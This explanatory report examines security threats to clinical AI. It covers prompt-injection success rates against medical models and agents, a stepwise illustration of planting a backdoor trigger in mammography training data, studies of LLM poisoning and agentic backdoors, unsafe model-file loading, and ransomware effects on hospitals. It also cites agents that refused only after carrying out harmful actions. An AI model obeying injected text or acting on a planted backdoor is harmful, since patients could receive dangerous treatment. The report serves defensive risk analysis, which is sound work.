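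The attacks produced the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). Without an injection, the models gave such advice in 4 of 108. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice was still present two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the attack could make larger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. It worked in 5 of 5 attempts each on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 4 of 5 on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models. The attack also requires the attacker to already control software in the patient's browser. Someone with that control could show the patient a fake answer without using the AI, although injection lets the model answer follow-up questions.

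### Results from 2026

Studies published in 2026 show that prompt injection still works, but success rates vary a lot with the model and the method.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added false text to 100 clips of surgery and endoscopy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the four models, fell from 80% accuracy to 50% when the text stayed on screen throughout, and to 71% when it appeared only briefly at the start. The false text made models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that wasn't there. Text disguised as ordinary device information was less effective than obvious text against most of the models, but equally effective against GPT-o4-mini-high.

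An attacker who injects false text can still mislead a system in which several AI agents discuss a case, even though the agents could correct each other's mistakes. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested this on medical exam questions with two freely downloadable models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They measured how often an injected passage changed a correct answer to the wrong answer the attacker wanted. This happened in 52% of cases when Llama worked alone and in 61% when it was used in one of the team systems. Qwen's rate was 29% alone and 27% in the same team system. The agents had all read the same false passage, so most of them made the same mistake.

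Existing defences stopped passages that contained instructions for the model, but were much less effective against a false note claiming that a team of specialists had agreed on the diagnosis. Even with the best existing defence, that note worked in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. Filters that look for suspicious commands miss the note because it contains none and resembles thousands of genuine notes in any hospital's records.

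After a model followed an injection, Sakib and colleagues asked it to check the injected passage separately against the patient's symptoms and test results, and it usually rejected the passage. The model had the medical knowledge to spot the error but didn't use it when the passage was part of the record. Adding such a check cut the attacks' success rate to between 4% and 7%.

A successful attack doesn't necessarily cause serious harm. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, rated 13 models' answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 4. A larger share of the harmful answers were moderate rather than severe when the attack came through a planted document than when it was in the user's question. Every planted-document test began with the document already in the model's input, so the results don't show how often an attacker could get it there.

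### Agents that can write to the record

The attacks so far produce false information and rely on a person to act on it. An AI agent can act by itself. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents in a simulated health record where they can create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. An injection that changed such an agent's actions could put a false order in the record.

Until recently, agents often got the format of an order wrong and the health record rejected it, which gave some protection against attacks. These errors are becoming less common, so agents can more reliably carry out requests from attackers as well as doctors. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that its medical model completed 94.0% of the tasks in another simulated health record, just ahead of 93.7% for the best general model in the comparison.

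Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, attacked an application that writes medical reports, in 500 trials with five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. In the original design, a single agent had access to every tool. Kearns then redesigned it so that each agent could reach only the tools and data that its task required:

| Where the attacker put the text | Original design | Redesign |
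|---|---|---|
| Records that the agent looks up | 31% | 10% |
| Free-text fields about the patient | 42% | 25% |

The redesign almost eliminated attacks that tried to steal data or misuse tools. It was much less effective against attacks that produced false diagnoses, which made up 32 of the 35 that still succeeded. Limiting an agent's access can't prevent false diagnoses, because an agent that writes reports must be able to write a diagnosis. Baydili and colleagues recommend that clinical agents also be able to recover from errors and pass decisions to a person.

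The largest test of agents, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers 14 fields of work, such as finance and customer service. It used an automated attacker to find the methods that worked best against agents running on models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Even the most resistant agent, Claude Code, did what the attacker wanted in about 25% of tests. Agents built with Google's toolkit did so in 55.7% of tests with hidden instructions. Some agents refused only after carrying out the harmful action, which in a hospital would be too late if the order had already gone to the pharmacy.

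These rates come from attacks that the researchers had refined in advance, so a typical criminal's first attempt would probably succeed less often.

### Would clinicians notice?

Hospitals usually rely on a doctor or nurse to catch the AI's mistakes. But people tend to accept a computer's advice even when they have the information to see that it's wrong, a habit known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this in 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%. The experiment didn't involve hacking, but a tampered score on the example hospital's mammography reader could have the same effect.

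Radiologists may not notice that an X-ray is fake. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. Only 41% noticed AI-generated images before they knew the set included them. Once they knew, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average, and years of experience made no difference. Their diagnoses were about 92% accurate on real and fake X-rays alike, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, so a fake could lead to treatment for a disease the patient does not have.

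Fakes made by newer image models are harder to detect. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists judged whether each chest X-ray was real. They caught 45% of the fakes, and only 34% of those the AI had based on a real person's normal X-ray. They also wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real X-rays as fake.

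After a few weeks of those false alarms, most people would stop reporting their suspicions. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 X-rays at the example hospital were fake, which is surely higher than the real rate. For every 1,000 X-rays, a radiologist as good as those in Wang's study would wrongly flag about 76 real ones and have a 45% chance of catching the fake one.

Clinicians are more likely to notice altered output when they have independent information. A doctor who reads a draft note soon after the consultation may notice an invented allergy because they remember what the patient said. They are less likely to catch it if they sign twenty drafts at the end of the day. The sepsis alert is the hardest case. A false alarm brings a nurse to the bedside, who can see that the patient is well, but if an attacker suppresses a real alert, nothing appears on the screen for anyone to question.

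## How can a model be corrupted before the hospital uses it?

An attacker can corrupt a model before it reaches the hospital by tampering with its training data, editing the finished model, or hiding harmful code in the files and software that come with it. The attacker does not need access to the hospital's network, and the corrupted model may still pass the hospital's tests.

### How data poisoning works

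Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. During training, a model makes a prediction for each example, compares it with the label (the answer on file) and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error. A false label therefore shifts the weights toward a wrong answer. A few random false labels make little difference, because thousands of correct examples shift the weights the other way. Poisoning works best when the altered examples share a feature that the clean ones lack, because then no clean examples counteract what the model learns about that feature.

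Suppose that an attacker wants the example hospital's mammography reader to miss cancers:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small bright square in one corner of the X-ray.
2. They add the square to a few hundred X-rays that show cancer, and label them all as normal.
3. The supplier trains the model on these and a million genuine X-rays. The model learns the usual signs of cancer, but it also learns that a square means "normal".
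4. Once the hospital is using the model, the attacker gets the square onto a patient's X-ray, and the reader gives it a low score.

Security researchers call this hidden rule a backdoor. The supplier's test images don't contain the square, so the backdoor has no effect during testing and the accuracy looks normal.

A few hundred poisoned images out of a million can matter because a model usually goes through its training data several times. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) calculate that 250 poisoned samples, seen three to five times each, give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures to the false rule.

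An attacker can also poison a model without using a trigger, by filling its training data with false claims about a topic. The model then gives worse answers to everyone who asks about that topic.

### Who can write to training data?

Someone can corrupt a model by altering the data it learns from. The example hospital's mammography reader learned from X-rays that other hospitals supplied, and its sepsis alert learned from patient records. Abtahi and colleagues list staff who could alter such data in their normal work, including radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators. They wouldn't need access to the model. If hospitals train a model together through federated learning, one dishonest hospital can send a poisoned update, and the others can't inspect the data behind it.

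The note-drafting tool's language model probably learned from huge amounts of text from the web. Anyone can publish on the web, but developers filter what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's website would end up in training data. They simulated the comments rather than posting them on real sites:

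| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page survives the filters for language and quality | 5.5% |

Multiplying the three gives the overall chance:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = about 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments, if the sites accepted them and the developer's software collected those pages again. Someone with an automated posting tool could easily post that many.

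### Medical misinformation in training text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested poisoning training data with false medical claims. They used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles and substituted these for some of the genuine text in the Pile, a popular public collection of text for training language models. They then trained models on the altered copies.

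In the first tests, researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on one medical field. The resulting models produced more misinformation about that field and more harmful answers on medical subjects they hadn't targeted, TechSpot reported.

The researchers then tried much smaller doses. In one test they replaced a million of the 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with misinformation about vaccines:

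1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 0.001%.

Misinformation making up 0.001% of a model's training data increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to a study quoted by Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The attack used 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that at this dose, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. The increase is a better measure of the poison's effect, because a clean model also makes mistakes.

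The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried. Such benchmarks usually consist of exam questions, and a model can choose the right answer but still write something dangerous when a patient asks about vaccines. Neither further training to follow instructions nor more careful prompts repaired the models.

The researchers had more success with a filter that checks the model's answers. It picks out medical phrases and compares them with a knowledge graph, a database of established links between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works. That figure doesn't show how often the filter flags correct answers. Attackers could also target the knowledge graph itself. Developers often build these graphs from medical papers, and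 in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could corrupt them with AI-written text.

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the largest version of Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as in their own test, so they multiplied the number of articles by 20. This assumes that the attacker must poison the same percentage of the data, however large the dataset is.

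That assumption appears to be wrong for backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each with some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

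The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. Souly and colleagues got a similar result for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. Adding up to 100 times as much clean data made little difference to the attack.

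It may take more than 250 articles to make a model give false information about vaccines. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, but the data would include a great many accurate articles about vaccines. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and a doctor would notice it immediately. The study didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through. In one of its experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

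### Follow-up studies in 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned only the web text used in the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command.

The backdoor survived. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, a trigger that would occur naturally on the victim's computer made the agent run the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. A rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant, worked on only 10.5%. The poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, against 58.3% for the clean model, so these tests did not reveal the poisoning.

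But this attack needed far more poisoned documents. The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents with the rare string, the attack worked on only 1.4% of requests. Souly's figure of 250 therefore seems to be a minimum for a very simple behaviour, and a hospital shouldn't assume that every backdoor needs so few.

It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu's experiments, the natural trigger worked on 13.1% of requests in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a mild preference for one company over a rival, using pairs such as Pfizer and Moderna. After clean instruction training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one about ten times larger kept less than 15%. Perhaps ordinary training corrects a general bias but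 does not remove a backdoor, because clean examples never contain the trigger.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that adding clean data during fine-tuning to dilute poisoned data can strengthen the attack instead. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were meant to make a model answer in German when a prompt contained a trigger. Training on these examples alone had almost no effect, but the backdoor appeared once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, probably because the model needs examples without the trigger to learn that the trigger matters. Adding unrelated data weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

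### Measurements and scenarios in health care

Abtahi and colleagues give the most detailed account of how poisoning might happen in hospitals. It is easy to misread, because it puts laboratory results from other studies next to scenarios that the researchers invented. They didn't poison any models themselves. Their main claims have very different foundations:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough | Laboratory experiments in other studies |
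| Attacks typically succeed at least 60% of the time | Laboratory experiments in other studies |
| Hospitals would often take 6 to 12 months to notice | The researchers' estimate |
| One poisoned supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions | The researchers' estimate |
| Fake patients could corrupt a health system's AI for $20,000 to $200,000 | Invented scenario |

Even the laboratory results come mostly from outside medicine. The image experiments mainly used standard collections of everyday pictures, with some medical images, and many of the text experiments used general language tasks.

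In one of the eight scenarios, an insider adds 250 to 300 altered images to a hospital's image archive (PACS). The hospital later retrains a pneumonia-detection model on images from the archive, and the model then misses the disease in certain groups of patients. Staff might mistake the errors for ordinary bias and never look for an attacker.

In the fake-patient scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. AI note-taking tools record the visits, and the hospital eventually trains other models on the notes. Everyone paid would have to keep the secret for a year or more, and Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no precedent. They have low confidence in three of their eight scenarios and medium confidence in the other five. A high rating would require direct support from studies relevant to health care.

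### Model files that run code

An attacker can publish a model that reads scans accurately but runs hidden code as soon as someone loads it. Many AI programs are written in Python, which has a common file format called pickle. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, and Python may carry out those instructions when it opens the file. The hidden code could copy patients' images, change the model's results or install ransomware. Safer formats store only the numbers that make up the model.

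Researchers have found this weakness several times in MONAI, a free toolkit for building medical imaging AI. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published one case, *CVE-2025-58757*, in September 2025. It describes a function that automatically unpacked certain pickle data without security checks, which could let hidden code run. This flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to vuln.today's *CVE-2025-58757*. OSV's *CVE-2025-58756*, from another database of software flaws, describes a similar problem with saved models. One part of MONAI loaded them safely, but other parts did not. Developers often download saved models to avoid the time and cost of training from scratch.

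Neither of these two flaws had a known fix when the databases published them. Kodem, a company that sells software security tools, reports in *CVE-2025-58757* that version 1.5.1 fixed the first one.

Another flaw took longer to fix. In April 2026, an advisory reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-89gg-p5r5-q6r4* (2026) described unsafe loading in a different part of MONAI and linked to version 1.5.2. A later advisory, Kodem's *GHSA-QXQ5-QHX6-94QW*, said that version 1.5.2 had never contained the fix. Nobody had changed the relevant file since July 2024. The fix came in version 1.6.0, so a hospital that had installed 1.5.2 would still have been exposed.

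MONAI 1.6.0 also fixed a flaw in how the software read ordinary data files, according to SecureLayer7's *MONAI NumpyReader Unsafe Deserialization via allow_pickle=True*. A hospital that checked only the models its staff download would have missed it.

These flaws are serious, but an attacker can exploit them only if someone loads the attacker's file, and many products that include MONAI may never use the unsafe functions. A hospital research group that downloads free models to try them out is more exposed than a radiology department with a finished product. The department might not know that its product contains MONAI unless the supplier provides a list of components.

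### Tampered models and updates

An attacker can corrupt a finished model by editing its weights, without poisoning its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* showed that changing 1.1% of a language model's weights could plant false medical facts. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false statements, and the model still did well on other biomedical tasks. An attacker could upload an altered copy of a popular free model for others to download.

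An attacker would usually have to break into the supplier to alter a commercial model, but the reward could be much greater, because the supplier would send the altered version to its customers as an update. Intruders did this to the American software company SolarWinds in 2020, hiding malicious code in updates to its network management tool. Abtahi and colleagues base their scenario of a poisoned medical AI supplier on that attack.

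A digital signature can show that nobody changed an update after the supplier signed it, but it would not reveal earlier tampering inside the supplier's own systems. The example hospital could at least delay an update to its mammography reader until staff had tested it. It couldn't do that with the note-drafting tool, which runs on the supplier's servers.

### What can a hospital check?

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that hospitals ask suppliers for their test records, try new AI in a separate test environment and test it again after updates. It also acknowledges that hospitals have difficulty verifying a supplier's data practices and the integrity of its models. The division of work looks roughly like this:

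| The hospital can check | Only the supplier can check |
|---|---|
| Whether the file it received matches the one the supplier released | Whether anyone tampered with the model before its release |
| Whether accuracy on its own patients changes after an update | Where the training data came from and who labelled it |
| Who can edit the data it sends for training | Whether other hospitals sent poisoned data |
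| Which model files and toolkits its own researchers use | How the finished product loads its files |

Even the supplier may not be able to check everything. A company that sells a note-drafting tool may have built it on another company's language model and might know little more than the hospital about how that model was trained.

Local tests are good at finding general damage, such as an update that makes the mammography reader worse at finding small tumours. They are poor at finding backdoors. Suppose that the hospital tests the new version on 500 old X-rays, and that the trigger is a natural feature found in 1 of every 10,000. The chance that the test includes even one such X-ray is:

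1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ = about 5%.

If it did include one, the result would be a single missed cancer, which staff would probably put down to ordinary error.

Abtahi and colleagues suggest running several models on the same cases, including older versions and rival products, and having radiologists review the disagreements. This doesn't require knowing the trigger, but no one has tested it as a defence against poisoning in a hospital. It would also miss a backdoor that all the models learned from the same poisoned data.

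### Is poisoning a practical threat?

Poisoning is cheap and hard to detect. The vaccine articles cost $5, the poisoned models passed their benchmarks, and in Hu's experiments the backdoor remained after training on clean data. An attacker with enough patience could reach many hospitals at once, because many use the same few note-drafting tools. The victims might never learn of the attack. Poisoning is therefore most attractive to a hostile government, or to a company that wants AI to recommend its drug.

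Most criminals have easier options than poisoning training data. Phishing a supplier's employee, for example, can give them a million patient records within days. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web can't be sure whether any developer will collect it, when the resulting model will appear, or which hospitals will buy it. They also have no obvious way to collect a ransom.

Attackers may also have easier ways to change a model's output than poisoning it. If a backdoor needs a planted trigger, the attacker must get that trigger into a patient's scan or record. With the same access, they could often alter the scan directly or use prompt injection, which doesn't require months of preparation. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools that look up documents or act as agents.

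The argument that attackers have easier options than corrupting training data is weaker for a hospital that trains a model on its own data than for most hospitals that buy finished products. An employee at such a hospital could know exactly which records the model will learn from and when it will go into use. By altering about one image each working day, a technician could alter 250 in a year, which would be 2.5% of the total if the hospital has 10,000 images.

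## What happens to clinical AI when ransomware hits?

Ransomware can stop a hospital's AI even if the attackers don't know the AI exists, because the AI runs on the computers they lock or needs the data on them. Ransomware has hit many hospitals, so there is evidence of how it affects patients. But those attacks disabled many computer systems at once, so the evidence doesn't show how much harm comes from losing the AI.

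### The course of an attack

A typical attack on a hospital goes like this:

1. The criminals get into one computer or account.
2. They spread through the network, looking for an administrator's password that opens most of it. They also look for backups to delete.
3. They copy data about patients and staff so that they can threaten to publish it.
4. They encrypt files on as many computers as they can and leave a ransom note.
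5. The hospital disconnects its computers to stop the damage spreading, including many that still work.
6. Staff clean or rebuild the systems and bring them back a few at a time.

Attackers usually get in through phishing emails or known flaws in software that the hospital hasn't updated, according to *Hacked to Pieces*, a study of ransomware in American hospitals by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. They often pay the ransomware's developers to use it, so they don't need to be expert programmers.

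The early stages of a ransomware attack can go unnoticed for days. In February 2024, criminals broke into the American payments company Change Healthcare with a stolen password, through a remote-access page that didn't ask for a second proof of identity. The chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that they launched the ransomware nine days later.

An AI model is stored as a file, so ransomware can encrypt it along with a hospital's letters and spreadsheets. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Ransomware typically creates a new key for each file, scrambles the file, then locks that key with the gang's "public" key, which can lock things but can't unlock them. The gang keeps the private key needed to unlock them, so the hospital can't recover its files by studying the ransomware.

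Hospitals often cause much of the shutdown themselves by taking systems offline. In October 2026, University Hospitals in Cleveland disconnected its systems from the internet after detecting unusual activity on its servers, according to News 5 Cleveland's *University Hospitals confirms cybersecurity incident caused outage, some services still disrupted* (2026). Disconnecting is usually sensible, because the hospital doesn't yet know how far the intruder has got, but it cuts off any AI that runs in the cloud.

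Recovery can take days or weeks. The University of New Mexico's hospitals recovered in two days in October 2026, while Luminis Health, which runs two hospitals in Maryland, needed five to six weeks that autumn (Boteler, 2026, *Luminis Health says systems are back online after cyberattack*). The example hospital assumes in its risk register that the sepsis alert will be down for three days, which may be optimistic.

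### Three ways the AI stops

**The ransomware encrypts the AI's server or model file.** The example hospital's mammography reader is exposed to this because it runs on site. The supplier can send a new copy of the model, but that copy may not include the hospital's settings, such as the connection to the PACS.

**The AI's inputs stop arriving.** Ransomware could leave a sepsis model undamaged but without data. When the health record is down, nurses write temperatures and blood pressures on paper, and the model doesn't receive them. The worst case is a partial failure, in which the screen still works but the data feed doesn't. A patient who scored as low-risk at 2 a.m. might still appear low-risk at noon, and staff could easily take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine.

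**The hospital, the supplier or another organisation that fears infection cuts the connection.** In 2020, ransomware hit a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's imaging referral network. The hospital lost its link to the network and had to use paper for diagnostic radiology, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a guide by American medical physicists.

The example hospital's three AI systems would fail in different ways:

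| What happens | Mammography reader | Sepsis alert | Note-drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware encrypts the hospital's servers | Stops | Stops | Supplier's servers keep running |
| The health record or PACS goes down | No new X-rays to read | No new vital signs or test results | Can still write drafts, but can't file them in the record |
| The hospital disconnects from the internet | Keeps working, but gets no updates | Keeps working if the internal network is up | Stops on the hospital's Wi-Fi; might work over a phone network |
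| Ransomware hits the supplier | Keeps working, but support may stop | Keeps working, but support may stop | Stops |

Of the three tools, the note-drafting tool is the most likely to keep working if the hospital is attacked, but also the most likely to fail if its supplier is attacked.

### The University of New Mexico, October 2026

The University of New Mexico's health system runs the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, the American category for hospitals that can treat the most serious injuries. It also has more than 30 clinics and receives about 100,000 emergency visits a year, according to *Cybersecurity issue forces New Mexico hospital to divert patients and close clinics* (Associated Press via ABC News, 2026).

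On Monday 26 October, employees received an alert on their phones. It told them to turn off and unplug all desktop computers and to take mobile devices off the hospital Wi-Fi, as Greig (2026), in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*, recounts. Statements from the UNM Health Sciences Center (2026), the part of the university that includes the hospitals, give the times for the rest of the day:

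| Time on Monday | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:30 p.m. | The hospitals limited new patients, and health systems in Albuquerque and Santa Fe took them instead |
| 2:30 p.m. | The hospitals began to resume work and bring systems back in phases |
| Rest of the day | Outpatient surgery and appointments remained suspended |
| 10:27 p.m. | The university announced that all clinics would see patients as scheduled on Tuesday |

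During the two-hour diversion, New Mexico had no emergency department that could treat the most serious injuries, the Associated Press reported. The university kept its medical school closed on Tuesday and told nonessential staff to stay home. On Wednesday it said all its facilities were working normally and that it had not paid a ransom.

A new gang called BYOD claimed the attack on Monday evening. It said it had compromised 36,000 machines and stolen data about patients, students and employees. Hospital officials said the attack reached only end-user devices (the computers staff work on), not the core servers, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). The FBI was still examining the evidence.

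The next day the gang apologised, saying it hadn't known that the machines helped patients, and offered the decryption keys for free, according to Greig (2026), in *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*. But it did not offer to return the data, and it told people that it would destroy their personal information if they got in touch and paid $2,500. The university warned patients and staff not to reply.

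None of these accounts mentions AI, so it is unclear which AI tools the hospitals were using and whether any stopped working. If the core servers were indeed unaffected, AI running on them could have kept working throughout the attack, but a doctor whose computer was unplugged couldn't have seen the results.

The effects of other attacks on clinical AI are no better documented. Reports usually list lost records, cancelled operations and diverted ambulances, and could easily leave out an AI tool. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist quoted in Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), says that even for radiology as a whole, there is no published data on successful attacks against hospital departments specifically.

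### Attacks on a shared supplier

A hospital can also lose a service when criminals attack the company that provides it. Change Healthcare handled the exchange of bills and insurance requests for much of the American health system. When ransomware shut it down in 2024, it affected hospitals that had not been attacked themselves. In an American Hospital Association survey the following month, 74% of nearly 1,000 hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care, including delays in getting insurers to approve treatment.

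The American Hospital Association (AHA) calls this spread the "ransomware blast radius". It advises hospitals to prepare to work without essential outside services for 30 days or longer.

Change Healthcare mainly handled payments, so an attack on a supplier of radiotherapy systems is closer to what might happen with clinical AI. The attack affected more than 40 health systems that stored data in the supplier's cloud, according to the AAPM report. One of them, Yale New Haven Health, had to suspend treatment for more than 200 cancer patients for over a week and transfer patients to other hospitals.

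The market for note-drafting tools is similarly concentrated. If the three leading products had equal shares of the installations in the Epic customer data described earlier, each would serve roughly:

2,784 hospitals × 62.6% with a tool × 80% from the three products ÷ 3 = 465 hospitals.

A single attack could therefore stop AI note drafting at hundreds of hospitals on the same day. Their doctors would have to type notes again, which would be slow and unpopular but much less dangerous than losing radiotherapy. An attack on a company that hosts sepsis alerts or reads emergency scans in the cloud would be more serious than the loss of note drafting.

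### Why check a restored model?

A hospital that has recovered its AI server can't assume the AI is safe to use. A faulty model may still produce plausible scores, so staff need to run several checks before relying on it.

One question after a ransomware attack is whether the AI model is the same as before. Criminals with an administrator's password could have edited the model as well as locking it. A ransomware gang has little reason to do this, but the hospital may not know who else was in the network. Staff can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, and compare it with the supplier's. This would reveal a change made inside the hospital, but not a backdoor added during training.

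The restored copy may also be out of date. If the hospital saved the copy in June and updated the model in August, restoring it could bring back a fault that the update had fixed. It could also undo later changes to settings, such as the threshold at which the sepsis alert warns a nurse.

Data connections can be restored incorrectly even when the model itself works correctly. Suppose the sepsis model expects lactate, a blood test that helps identify severe sepsis, in millimoles per litre. A normal result is about 1. If the rebuilt connection sends the same result in milligrams per decilitre, the model receives a 9 and treats a healthy patient as critically ill. Staff would quickly notice so many false alarms. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because a very sick patient's result would look normal and trigger no alert.

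Patient records may have gaps after an attack. University Hospitals reopened its patient portal on about 7 November, nearly two weeks after it confirmed the attack. Patients could still see delays in new test results while staff reconciled the data, according to *University Hospitals says MyChart now accessible after cybersecurity incident* (Gray, 2026). A sepsis model that reads an incomplete record might miss a worsening trend. It could also react to old readings if staff type in several days of paper charts at once.

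The example hospital could test for most of these faults by running the restored model on old cases whose original scores it had saved. If the model, settings and inputs are the same, the scores should normally match. Old cases alone wouldn't reveal a problem with the live data feed, so the hospital could then run the sepsis alert on current patients for a few days without showing the warnings to nurses, and compare the warnings with the patients' charts.

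### Deaths at hospitals under attack

The strongest evidence that ransomware kills patients comes from *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), the published version of the study by McGlave and colleagues. The researchers built a database of ransomware attacks on health care and linked it to claims from Medicare, the American public insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The working paper covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

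Comparing attacked hospitals with all other hospitals could mislead, because the attacked ones were busier and less likely to be rural. The supplemental appendix to the published version of *Hacked to Pieces* describes a comparison with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. For example, a hospital attacked in March could be compared with one attacked in September, using data from the same weeks in March. Both were eventually attacked, so they differ mainly in the date of the attack. The working paper also found no unusual changes in patient numbers or death rates in the weeks before an attack.

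Among patients already in hospital when a ransomware attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Focusing on these patients avoids distortion from new arrivals, who might be less sick than usual because ambulances have taken the worst cases elsewhere. The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

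About 3 in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients normally die in hospital, but during an attack about 4 in 100 do, according to an earlier version of the study reported by SecureWorld (2024). That version estimated that ransomware had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years. The total across all patients is probably higher, because many have other insurance.

Suppose that ransomware hits the example hospital when it has 300 inpatients, and 150 of them are on Medicare. The expected number of extra deaths among the Medicare patients is:

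150 × (0.04 − 0.03) = 1.5.

The hospital would expect about 4.5 of these patients to die even without an attack. It couldn't tell from its own figures whether a sixth death was due to the attack or to chance, so researchers need to combine data from many attacks to detect the effect.

McGlave and colleagues found the largest increases in deaths during the most severe attacks and among Black patients. The link with severity makes it more likely that the attacks caused the deaths. But insurance claims can't show which failure mattered in each case, such as a missing scan or a drug record that nobody could open.

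Shorter attacks may do much less harm. The WannaCry ransomware infected parts of Britain's National Health Service in 2017. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found that admissions fell by about 6% at infected hospitals. They found no difference in mortality, but the attack lasted less than a day and recovery was fairly quick.

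In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in London. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one of several contributing factors. No AI was reported to be involved, but the delay would also have held up a sepsis model that needs blood results.

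### Effects on neighbouring hospitals

Patients who can't go to the attacked hospital go somewhere else. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, measured this in San Diego. In May 2021, ransomware hit a health system with four hospitals, which lost its electronic records and imaging systems and took four weeks to recover. The researchers studied 19,857 visits to two emergency departments at a neighbouring system that the attack hadn't infected:

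| Measure at the two departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
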